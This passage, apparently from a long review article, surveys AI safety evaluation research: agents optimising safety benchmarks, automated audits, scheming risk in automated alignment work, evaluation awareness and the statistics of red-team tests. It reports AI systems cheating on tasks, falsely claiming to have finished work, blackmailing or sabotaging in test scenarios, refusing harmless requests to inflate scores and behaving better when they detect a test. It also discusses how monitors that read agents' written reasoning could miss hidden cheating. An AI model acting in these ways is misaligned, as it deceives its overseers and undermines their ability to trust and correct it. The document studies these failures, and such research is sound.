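| Social bias | Lets a person's demographic group shape what it writes | 60% |
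| Privacy violation | Reveals or uses personal information improperly | 57% |
| Power seeking | Takes harmful or covert actions to gain an advantage | 41% |
| Hallucination | Makes claims that its source doesn't support | 40% |
| Concealing uncertainty | Answers confidently when it doesn't know | 39% |
| Sycophancy | Gives in to a user's mistaken belief | 26% |

Each figure is for the best of many methods (about 150 or more for every failure except reward hacking), so luck probably inflates it a little. A method with a low figure may also have improved a lot on one benchmark. The best sycophancy method closed 68% of the headroom on one benchmark and 33% on another, so it must have closed less than 10% on the third.

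Training can also improve a model's safety scores by making it worse at everything. Chen and colleagues therefore tested general knowledge, school maths and instruction-following, and rejected a method if the 95% confidence interval for any of these scores fell entirely below the untrained model's. With only 200 or 300 questions per test, this check misses drops smaller than about 11 to 13 points, so, as with Prentice's fourth criterion, a smaller test is easier to pass. Instruction-following got worse under all ten winning methods, by 9.5 to 12 points in five cases. Any one of these drops could be due to chance, but it is hard to explain all ten that way.

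### Tests the agents had not optimised

For each failure, the researchers hid from the agents one benchmark that tested the same kind of misbehaviour in a different setting. The hidden benchmark for prompt injection, for example, put the model in charge of software tools. The one for power seeking was less demanding because it used new games from a benchmark the agents were already optimising. In all ten cases, the highest-scoring method beat the untrained model on the hidden benchmark.

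The researchers also applied the methods to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger, and the gains on the hidden benchmarks persisted. Some of these models came from a different developer, which makes the result more convincing. But the largest had only 14 billion parameters, and the weak-to-strong method had also worked on small models before it failed to help Claude Sonnet 4.

The test closest to real behaviour used Petri, an open-source auditing tool that Anthropic released in October 2025 and later handed to Meridian Labs, a nonprofit. One AI model, the auditor, invents a situation that might provoke the failure and talks to the model under test. A judge model then rates the worst behaviour in the conversation from 1 (safe) to 10. For a jailbreak, 1 means a clear refusal and 8 or more means concrete help with something harmful. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was both the auditor and the judge.

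The trained models did better than the untrained ones on Petri for almost every failure, in conversations of one, three and five turns. This is the study's best evidence of safer behaviour, because the researchers had not used Petri to choose the methods. They had picked the leading method that did best on the hidden benchmarks.

### Why one benchmark was not enough

To find out whether the agents needed several benchmarks, the researchers gave a team only one, for prompt injection. The team's best method closed 70.9% of the headroom on that benchmark. On two other prompt-injection benchmarks, which the team had not optimised for, it closed 2.0% of the headroom on one and made the model worse on the other (−11.9%).

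However, the method closed 69.4% of the headroom on the tool-use benchmark that had served as the hidden test in the main experiment. Anyone who had checked only that benchmark would have concluded that the method worked generally. A single hidden test can therefore miss the same problem as a single test the method was optimised on.

A larger experiment on jailbreaks gave a clearer result. Three teams of eight agents each optimised a different benchmark:

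| Benchmark optimised | Headroom closed by the median agent's best method |
|---|---|
| HarmBench | 69.3% |
| JailbreakBench | 24.2% |
| StrongREJECT | 79.2% |

The researchers then tried each team's winner on three benchmarks it had not optimised for. On a scale from 0 to 1, the average change was within 0.03 of zero for all three winners. In the main experiment, by contrast, agents that optimised for several jailbreak tests together found a method that improved the score on the hidden test.

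The jailbreak teams also found that refusing almost everything raises the score. On StrongREJECT, methods that the researchers rejected for refusing too many harmless requests closed 95.2% of the headroom, compared with 43.1% for the methods they accepted. In the worst cases, the model answered as few as 6% of harmless requests. A benchmark of only harmful requests can't distinguish such a model from a well-behaved one.

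Anthropic had a similar problem when training its own models. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes tests in which Claude could blackmail someone or sabotage a rival's work to achieve its goals. Training on many similar scenarios, with carefully reasoned responses, cut the rate of misbehaviour on these tests from 22% to about 3%, but did not reduce misalignment in separate automated audits. The researchers call such training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

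They got better results from conversations in which a *user* faces an ethical dilemma and Claude gives advice. A dataset of this kind matched the gain from a set of test-like scenarios 28 times its size, and the model trained on it did best in the audit. OpenAI has also had some success with broader training. In *Reinforcement learning towards broadly and persistently beneficial models*, Jagadeesh, Arora and colleagues (2026) trained a model to show traits such as honesty and openness to correction in realistic conversations. It then beat a comparable model on 44 of 53 benchmarks not used in the training.

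### Does a higher score mean a safer model?

The winning methods show that large benchmark gains can come with better audits. But a developer choosing between two methods needs to know whether the one with the higher benchmark score will also be safer. For two failures, the researchers audited methods from the bottom to the top of the benchmark ranking, with 100 conversations per method:

| Method | Deception, audit score | Prompt injection, audit score |
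|---|---|---|
| Untrained model | 7.5 | 8.7 |
| Near the bottom of the ranking | 8.1 | 7.8 |
| 10th percentile | 7.0 | 5.6 |
| Near the middle | 5.4 | 2.5 |
| Winner | 5.7 | 2.1 |

Lower audit scores indicate safer behaviour. Moving from the bottom of the ranking to the middle lowered the score a great deal, but moving from the middle to the top made little difference. On deception, the top-ranked method scored slightly worse than the mid-ranked one, though the difference was well within the margin of error.

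The lowest-ranked deception method had a small positive benchmark score but left the model significantly worse in the audit than no training. This resembles the surrogate paradox, with the audit standing in for the true outcome. A gain that small could also be benchmark noise, in which case the method did harm but there was no paradox.

Chen and colleagues suggest three explanations for the flattening. The benchmarks may stop being informative above a certain score, or the small models may already be about as safe as 30 minutes of training can make them. The gains may also be continuing, but too slowly to detect with four methods.

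These comparisons have the right form for trial-level evidence because each training method is an intervention with one effect on the benchmarks and another on the audit. But with only four methods per failure, even a correlation of 0.9 between the two effects would have a 95% interval from −0.45 to almost 1, calculated as in the time-horizon example. Choosing methods from across the whole ranking also makes the relationship look stronger than it would among good methods. Schultzberg made the same criticism of benchmarks that companies validate on models of very different ability.

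Another experiment suggests that benchmark scores are a poor guide near the top. Agents worked on sycophancy and power seeking again, this time with a rule that an AI judge had to find each proposed method surprising:

| Failure | Headroom closed, usual rules | Headroom closed, surprising methods only | Audit of the surprising method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy | 23% | 34% | Worse, and barely better than no training |
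| Power seeking | 41% | 41% | Much better |

On sycophancy, the method with the higher benchmark score did worse in the audit. On power seeking, the benchmarks did not favour the method that turned out to be much safer. So the evidence supports using benchmarks to discard weak methods, but not to pick the best of the good ones.

Better evidence would be fairly easy to get. Nine of the ten failures have at least 150 proposed methods, and each method takes about half an hour to train, so researchers could audit several dozen chosen at random. They would still have to account for similarities among the methods. On sycophancy, for example, 98% used the same basic technique, so a strong relationship among them might not hold for a new kind of method.

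### The comparison with human researchers

Anthropic paid 28 researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety to propose methods for seven of the failures. The researchers had up to eight hours per idea and submitted 30 ideas. The agents beat the best human idea on all seven failures, after an average of 6.4 hours.

The agents could learn from every result, but the humans never saw how their ideas performed and had no chance to improve them, so Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct comparison. On jailbreaks, the agents took 14.5 hours to overtake an untested human idea that closed only about 10% of the headroom, which suggests that much of the agents' advantage came from repeated attempts.

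The headline result also compares the agents' best method with the average human idea. On deception, Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the headroom on average across several runs, while the six human ideas closed 20% on average. But the agents' best method was only a fifth better than the best human one. The two methods were also very similar, since both trained the model to give the same honest answer under pressure as it gave without pressure.

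The agents' main advantage is that they cost less than human researchers. Each agent used about $4 of computing per hour, not counting the chips for training, compared with $150 an hour for a human researcher. At that rate, five agents working for 6.4 hours would cost $128, less than a researcher's pay for one hour.

Starting the agents from a human idea did not help either. The 30 runs that began with a human idea ended with scores similar to those of the 30 runs in which the agents chose their own direction. This is evidence about improving scores on chosen benchmarks, not about choosing the benchmarks, which people did in this study. They also checked by hand that each benchmark measured the intended failure.

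Cheating was less of a problem than in the weak-to-strong experiment. A monitor found it in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same model, hoping to get a higher score by chance. None of the winning methods depended on cheating that the monitor caught. But the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, so it might miss cheating by an agent that was better at hiding its intentions.

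### Claude Sonnet 5 trains a stronger model

The small models in the main experiment were much weaker than the agents improving them, but if AI companies automate alignment research, they may want a current model to align a more capable successor. To test this, Chen and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 5 the task of aligning an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Opus 4.8 was only slightly more capable, scoring 158 on an index of general capability, compared with 156 for Sonnet 5.

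Sonnet 5 had to address all ten failures together, and could create training data but not new training methods. It tried more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used around 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap to a perfect audit score. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full alignment training, closed 72%.

This result is less impressive than it looks, because Sonnet 5 was optimising for its score on the Petri audit itself. In the main experiment, Petri was an independent test of gains on the benchmarks. Here, the researchers chose the winner by its Petri score and reported no separate test. Anthropic's claim that the new data is roughly 15,000 times more efficient than its production procedure also compares a narrow task with a much broader one, since the released model's training had to cover far more than these ten failures.

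The trial also doesn't show whether methods that raise benchmark scores on small models work on a production model. Sonnet 5 didn't use those benchmarks and developed its data directly on the large model.

The researchers had also let agents optimise the audit on two open models, with 32 and 72 billion parameters, and found that refusing requests can raise the score. On the smaller model, the best method that passed all the checks scored 21.6% on a version of headroom closed. Another scored 48.0%, but the researchers rejected it because the model refused too many harmless requests. Of the 73 methods they rejected, 69 failed for this reason. In the Opus trial, they also checked for excessive refusals and for signs that the model had detected that it was being tested. These checks rule out two known ways of gaming the audit, but there may be others.

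### From audits to real use

Petri is itself a surrogate, because the true outcome is how a model behaves when people use it. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that neither their benchmarks nor their audits measure this directly. The audit might mislead if a model recognises it as a test. The two open models showed almost no sign of doing so before training, so this is mainly a concern for more capable models such as Opus 4.8.

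Anthropic's *Petri 2.0* (2026) added features to make the scenarios more realistic. In later work, Anthropic gave the auditor real instructions, tools and code from deployed systems. In audits for reward hacking, the simulated conversations were then judged more realistic in 32.8% of comparisons, up from 4.6%. The rate of reward hacking did not change significantly. This result is mildly reassuring about the less realistic audits, although it covers only one kind of failure.

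OpenAI has tested a pre-release measure against actual use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers replayed past conversations using a new model, GPT-5.4, to predict how often it would misbehave after release. For types of misbehaviour whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5, they predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on a set of deliberately difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance. Nobody has made a similar comparison for the methods in the August study, so we don't know how much a two-point improvement in a Petri score would reduce misbehaviour in real use.

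Later training might also undo the gains. The agents trained each small model for about half an hour, but a company might follow safety training with a lot of reinforcement learning on other tasks. Evidence from other methods is mixed but fairly encouraging. Plaut (2026), in *Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents*, trained four open models to use software tools more safely and then to be more helpful, and the models kept 84% of the safety gain. Earlier studies of chatbots, which measured whether models refused harmful requests, found that even harmless further training could make them less safe.

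At Anthropic, Kutasov and colleagues found that improvements from training on documents about Claude's principles lasted through later reinforcement learning. The reinforcement learning also rewarded harmless behaviour, so it was an easier test than training for coding or research would be. OpenAI's model with beneficial traits held up somewhat better than a comparison model when Jagadeesh and colleagues trained both to give bad medical advice. Safety gains can therefore last, but that depends on the original training and on what comes after it. The agents' methods would have to be tested to find out whether their gains last too.

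When a failure had no benchmark, the agents also had nothing to optimise. Some failures may be too rare to measure, and others may appear only in more capable models or during work that lasts for days. Chen and colleagues suggest training a model on the record of earlier generations to predict which failures the next generation will have, so that researchers can build tests in advance. Such a forecast would be least reliable for a kind of failure that no earlier model had shown.

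## Alignment research that no benchmark can grade

A developer assessing whether its next model is safe has no answer key. Someone has to decide which tests matter, how far their results apply to real use, and what the results show together. *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, by Aleksandr Bowkis and three colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that handing this work to AI could produce safety assessments that look convincing but are badly wrong, even if the AI isn't trying to sabotage anything.

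### How a careful assessment could go wrong

The paper considers a plan in which each generation of AI agents works with people to align the next. The research ends in an overall safety assessment, which estimates how likely the new model is to be scheming, meaning that it pursues a hidden goal. If the estimate is low enough, the developer deploys the model and has it help align its successor.

Much of the work behind that estimate has no checkable result. Anyone can see whether a program runs, and people reliably recognise a bus in a photo even if they can't explain how. But experts may disagree about what an honesty test implies for a much more capable model, and they may all be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues call such work a "hard-to-supervise fuzzy task", meaning that it has no clear criteria for success and that human judgment about it is systematically flawed.

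Some errors will therefore get past human reviewers. Many 19th-century physicists believed in the aether, a medium that light supposedly travelled through, until experiments and a better theory changed their minds. Alignment researchers may not get the chance to correct a mistake in time, because an overoptimistic assessment can lead a company to deploy a misaligned model before anyone finds the error.

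AI errors may also be harder to catch than human ones. Training on human approval removes only the mistakes that reviewers notice. Agents also make mistakes that a reviewer wouldn't think to look for, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py", which reveals the purpose of a test to the model taking it. Agents can produce more research than people can check carefully, and may one day use arguments that people can't follow. Copies of one model share weights and training data, so they tend to make the same mistakes.

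Current models misreport their work. The paper cites company tests with impossible coding tasks, in which Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45% of the time and GPT-5.5 falsely said it had finished in 29% of samples. But people caught these errors. The paper does not measure whether reviewers miss more errors in AI research than in human research, so that premise is plausible but untested.

### Ten papers with one assumption in common

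Even if the uncertainty estimate in every paper is correct, an overall assessment based on those papers can be wrong. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each suggest the next model isn't scheming but all depend on the same theory of how models behave, so an error in that theory could undermine all ten.

Suppose reviewers start at even odds that the model is scheming, and the theory has a 10% chance of being wrong. A safe model gives a reassuring result in 80% of studies. A scheming model gives one in 40% of studies if the theory is right, but in 80% if the theory is wrong, because the studies then can't distinguish a scheming model from a safe one.

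Taken alone, each paper is modest evidence of safety. A scheming model would produce its result $0.9 \times 40\% + 0.1 \times 80\% = 44\%$ of the time, so the paper multiplies the odds of scheming by $44/80 = 0.55$. If reviewers treat the ten papers as independent, the odds become

$$0.55^{10} \approx 0.0025,$$

a probability of about 0.25%. But the theory is either right for all ten papers or wrong for all ten, so the correct odds are

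$$0.9 \times 0.5^{10} + 0.1 \approx 0.101,$$

a probability of about 9%. The reviewers have underestimated the risk by a factor of 36, although no single paper contains a mistake.

More papers of the same kind would hardly help. Even a thousand would leave the probability at 9.1%, while one equally informative paper that didn't depend on the theory would lower it to 4.8%. This is a serious problem for automated research, whose main advantage is volume. Reviewers need to know which assumptions the papers share, but they lack that information, and some shared assumptions may be ones nobody has noticed.

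### How much alignment work needs such judgment

Jan Leike, an alignment researcher at Anthropic, is more optimistic. In *Alignment is not solved* (2026), Leike points out that researchers can already measure progress in several areas, using PGR for weak-to-strong training, automated audits for production models, and automated attacks for control, which aims to keep even a misaligned model from doing harm. Judgments of taste take up only a small part of the alignment team's time, so automating the rest would still help a lot. Developers also need only a model that is about as good as they are at alignment research and that they can trust to continue the work, rather than having to align a superintelligence themselves. People can still read and understand the work of a model at that level.

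Carlsmith (2025), in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, makes a related distinction between experimental and more conceptual alignment research. A lot of alignment research is experimental and looks like normal science, which people have a good record of evaluating. Automating that part first could help researchers automate the more conceptual part safely.

These are good reasons to expect AI to speed up alignment research, but weaker reasons to trust the final assessment, because a quick decision can still determine whether the result is right. Measurable work also contains many small judgments, such as which behaviours an automated audit should look for. Someone has to judge whether a high PGR on small models means anything for a production model like Claude Sonnet 4.

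Leike suggests making up for models' poor taste by having them try many ideas and replicate the most interesting results. Replication is a good way to catch lucky runs, but a model that repeats its own experiment with the same mistaken assumption will probably get the same wrong answer. Leike also admits that Anthropic made little progress on hard fuzzy tasks in 2025, despite spending much of the year on them.

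Skill at tasks that people can check might extend to tasks they can't. For example, a developer could train a model to predict the results of existing honesty tests, and hope that it learns to design better ones. Bowkis and colleagues reply that if those tests don't reliably measure honesty, the model will learn to predict an unreliable measure. Models already write well, but people can judge writing, so this is weak evidence that skill will extend to tasks where human feedback is wrong.

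Another approach is to break a hard question into parts that people can judge, for instance by having two AI systems debate it. This helps if the parts are easier to judge, but someone still has to combine the answers. Existing debate methods treat a claim as a chain of deductions, whereas a safety assessment combines uncertain pieces of evidence that may share a flaw, as the ten papers do.

Researchers can test both approaches on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't. The non-experts supervise the AI, and the experts then grade the result. This test has the same weakness as weak-to-strong training, because success wouldn't prove that the method works on questions that even experts can't answer.

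Human researchers also share mistaken assumptions, as they did about the aether, and Bowkis and colleagues accept that human safety assessments can fail in the same way. But separate groups of people tend to make somewhat different mistakes and readily point out each other's, while the mistakes of a thousand copies of one model vary much less. Using models from several developers would help to the extent that the models' errors differ.

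Reviewers could also trust AI research less. In the example, reviewers who suspected a common flaw would stay near 9% instead of announcing 0.25%. If the company was willing to wait, the result would be slow progress rather than false confidence.

### TASTE: agreement with experts in place of an answer key

If nobody can grade a research judgment directly, one option is to compare it with the judgments of experienced people. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) introduces a benchmark of 92 pairs of AI safety research proposals, in which a model has to identify the proposal in each pair that experienced researchers preferred.

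Claude Opus 4.6 wrote the 135 proposals in answer to 45 research questions. Ten safety researchers with six months to four years of experience judged them. For each question, four of the researchers independently scored the proposals from 1 to 5 and recorded their confidence. They then discussed their disagreements in pairs and revised their scores.

At first, when one researcher preferred a proposal, researchers from the other discussion pair shared that preference 53% of the time, close to the 50% expected by chance. Agreement rose to 68% for judgments that researchers held with strong confidence after discussion. Baig and colleagues kept only pairs of proposals that a researcher with such confidence had scored at least two points apart, and they limited how often each proposal could appear.

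The estimated human agreement on the final benchmark is 77%. Many pairs combine proposals from different questions, which often had different judges, so the estimate draws each proposal's score separately from researchers outside the original discussion. Agreement was 83% when the same outside researcher had scored both proposals, which was true of only 50 of the 92 pairs.

Claude Fable 5 scored highest of the models, at 60%, and nearly all the others were within the range expected from guessing. Because there were so few pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about 10 points either way. More thinking helped Fable 5, which scored 48% at its lowest effort setting.

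Part of Fable 5's difficulty seems to be a bias toward judging proposals by how well they answer the question. The instructions told people and models not to focus on this, but models often did. Fable 5 scored 69% on the 74 pairs that combined different questions. If that figure is comparable with the overall 60%, it got only about a quarter of the other 18 pairs right, which is worse than guessing. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, models improved by 17 points on those 18 pairs.

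The comparison with people needs some care, because the researchers had discussed the proposals and the models had not. The researchers also spent only about ten minutes on each proposal, including the discussion. One researcher supplied 38 of the 92 preferred answers, and four supplied none, so a high score could partly mean that a model had learned one person's taste.

Agreement with experts is a reasonable surrogate for how useful a model's feedback would be to them, but a much weaker one for whether the research would succeed. Nobody carried out the proposed projects. If the experts share a mistaken belief, a model scores higher on TASTE for agreeing with it and lower for correctly disagreeing. About 23% of the disagreements came from different expectations about matters such as how well a technique would work, and discussion can bring people closer to agreement on these without making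 them right. The filtering also removes many of the hardest cases, because confident experts tend to agree on the easier ones. Carrying out a random sample of the projects would be a better test, though each is meant to take about four months.

### When a model recognises the test

A safety score can also mislead when a model recognises that it is being tested, which is called *evaluation awareness*. Suppose a model misbehaves in 10% of ordinary situations but only 2% of those it recognises as tests. If it recognises 30% of the tests, its measured rate is 7.6%. If a new version recognises 80%, the measured rate falls to 3.6%, although the model is no safer in use.

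*UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) describes two ways to check whether a model recognizes that it is being tested. Researchers can count how often the model mentions being tested, or ask it to tell test records from real ones. Making tests more realistic has limits, because some dangers arise only in high-stakes jobs that nobody yet gives to AI, and a well-informed model given such a job would have good reason to suspect a test.

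Counting how often a model mentions being tested may miss much of its awareness. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, studied six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters. A simple measurement of each model's internal activity could distinguish test prompts from real conversations better than chance, but at least 93.9% of each model's answers contained no sign of awareness. The correlation between the internal signal and what the model wrote never exceeded 0.19. The internal signal isn't a perfect measure of awareness either, because it might partly reflect differences in style between tests and chats. Heidari and colleagues also mention an outside group that declined to assess a leading model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often.

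Models don't always behave better in tests than in real use. Hsu and Arnesen (2026), in *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, compared six models in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real situations, and all six did worse in the tests. Telling a model that it was being tested made no significant difference. Telling it what the test measured improved its performance substantially, and telling it a false purpose for the test made its performance worse. For instance, a model that thinks it is taking a test of persistence might ignore a warning that it would respect in real use.

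A small experiment on LessWrong points in the same direction. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 took a forbidden shortcut in 34% of attempts at one task, but in only 7% when an added sentence described the task as part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. The same sentence barely affected the earlier Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The sentence hints at what the benchmark measures, so this result is compatible with OpenAI's finding. The work took only a couple of days, and peralice calls it very tentative.

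When Anthropic looked inside Claude Mythos 5.2 during its automated audits, it found signs in 43% of the transcripts that awareness of a test had shaped a real choice, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. But cheema (2026) objects in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* that the company gave little indication of how much this changed the model's behaviour, or in which direction. Readers can't correct the audit score without that information, since the OpenAI results show that the error could go either way. A year and several models earlier, Leike thought the effect was fairly minor in Claude Opus 4.5, which became both less aware of tests and less misaligned after Anthropic removed one training dataset.

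### What a good safety score supports

Safety scores are still useful, but these problems limit the conclusions they can support. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, sets three conditions for drawing conclusions about real use. The test must be large enough, its inputs must resemble those the model will receive, and good behaviour must carry over to attacks that weren't in the test.

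Size is the easiest to calculate. AdvBench, a widely used set of harmful requests, has 520 prompts. If a model produces nothing harmful in $n$ independent trials, the 95% upper limit on its harm rate is

$$1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is 0.57% for 520 prompts, or about one in 174. That is useful evidence about common failures and almost none about rare ones:

| True rate of harmful output | Chance of a perfect score on 520 prompts | Prompts needed to cut that chance below 5% |
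|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 0.5% | 299 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 59.4% | 2,995 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 94.9% | 29,956 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99.5% | 299,572 |

Anthropic used even smaller audits, of 100 conversations, to compare training methods. If an audit found no misbehaviour, it would show only that the misbehaviour rate was probably below 3%.

Benchmark prompts are often variations on a few templates, so their results are not fully independent. This weakens the evidence for the same reason that the ten papers' common theory does. With 25 prompts per template and a correlation of 0.1 between their results, Kaur's correction reduces 520 prompts to the equivalent of about 153 independent ones.

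A skilled attacker can provide stronger evidence than a long list of prompts. Suppose a team's attacks succeed against 90% of unsafe models and 10% of acceptable ones. If its attacks on a new model fail, the odds that the model is unsafe drop ninefold. A team that broke 90% of unsafe models and 85% of acceptable ones would seem just as skilled, but its failure would cut the odds by only a third. A company must test its team's attacks on both known unsafe models and acceptable ones to find out which kind of team it has. Kaur notes that companies often build suitable unsafe models but almost never report the success rate.

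Even a precise failure rate on a benchmark doesn't measure how often harm occurs. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and found that 81% tested only for known risks and 79% relied mainly on pass-or-fail rates. Only 36 distinguished more severe harms from less severe ones.

How often people make a request also matters. In one of the paper's examples, Claude 3 Haiku refused 95.1% of test prompts involving hate or toxicity and 84.8% of those involving sexual content. But sexual content appeared in 5.9% of a sample of real conversations, and hate or toxicity in only 0.14%. Multiplying each failure rate by how common the subject is gives about 7 failures per 100,000 queries for hate or toxicity and 900 for sexual content. (The paper's table gives a lower figure for sexual content, which doesn't match its inputs.)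 Fairly similar refusal rates can therefore mean a 130-fold difference in exposure, before counting how much harm each failure does.

A perfect score on AdvBench would thus support the claim that the model probably gives a harmful answer to less than 0.57% of similar requests. To say the same about real use, a company needs evidence that the requests are representative and that the model behaves the same way in tests as in use. For harms too rare for any practical benchmark to measure, Kaur recommends that companies say so and state what other evidence they rely on.
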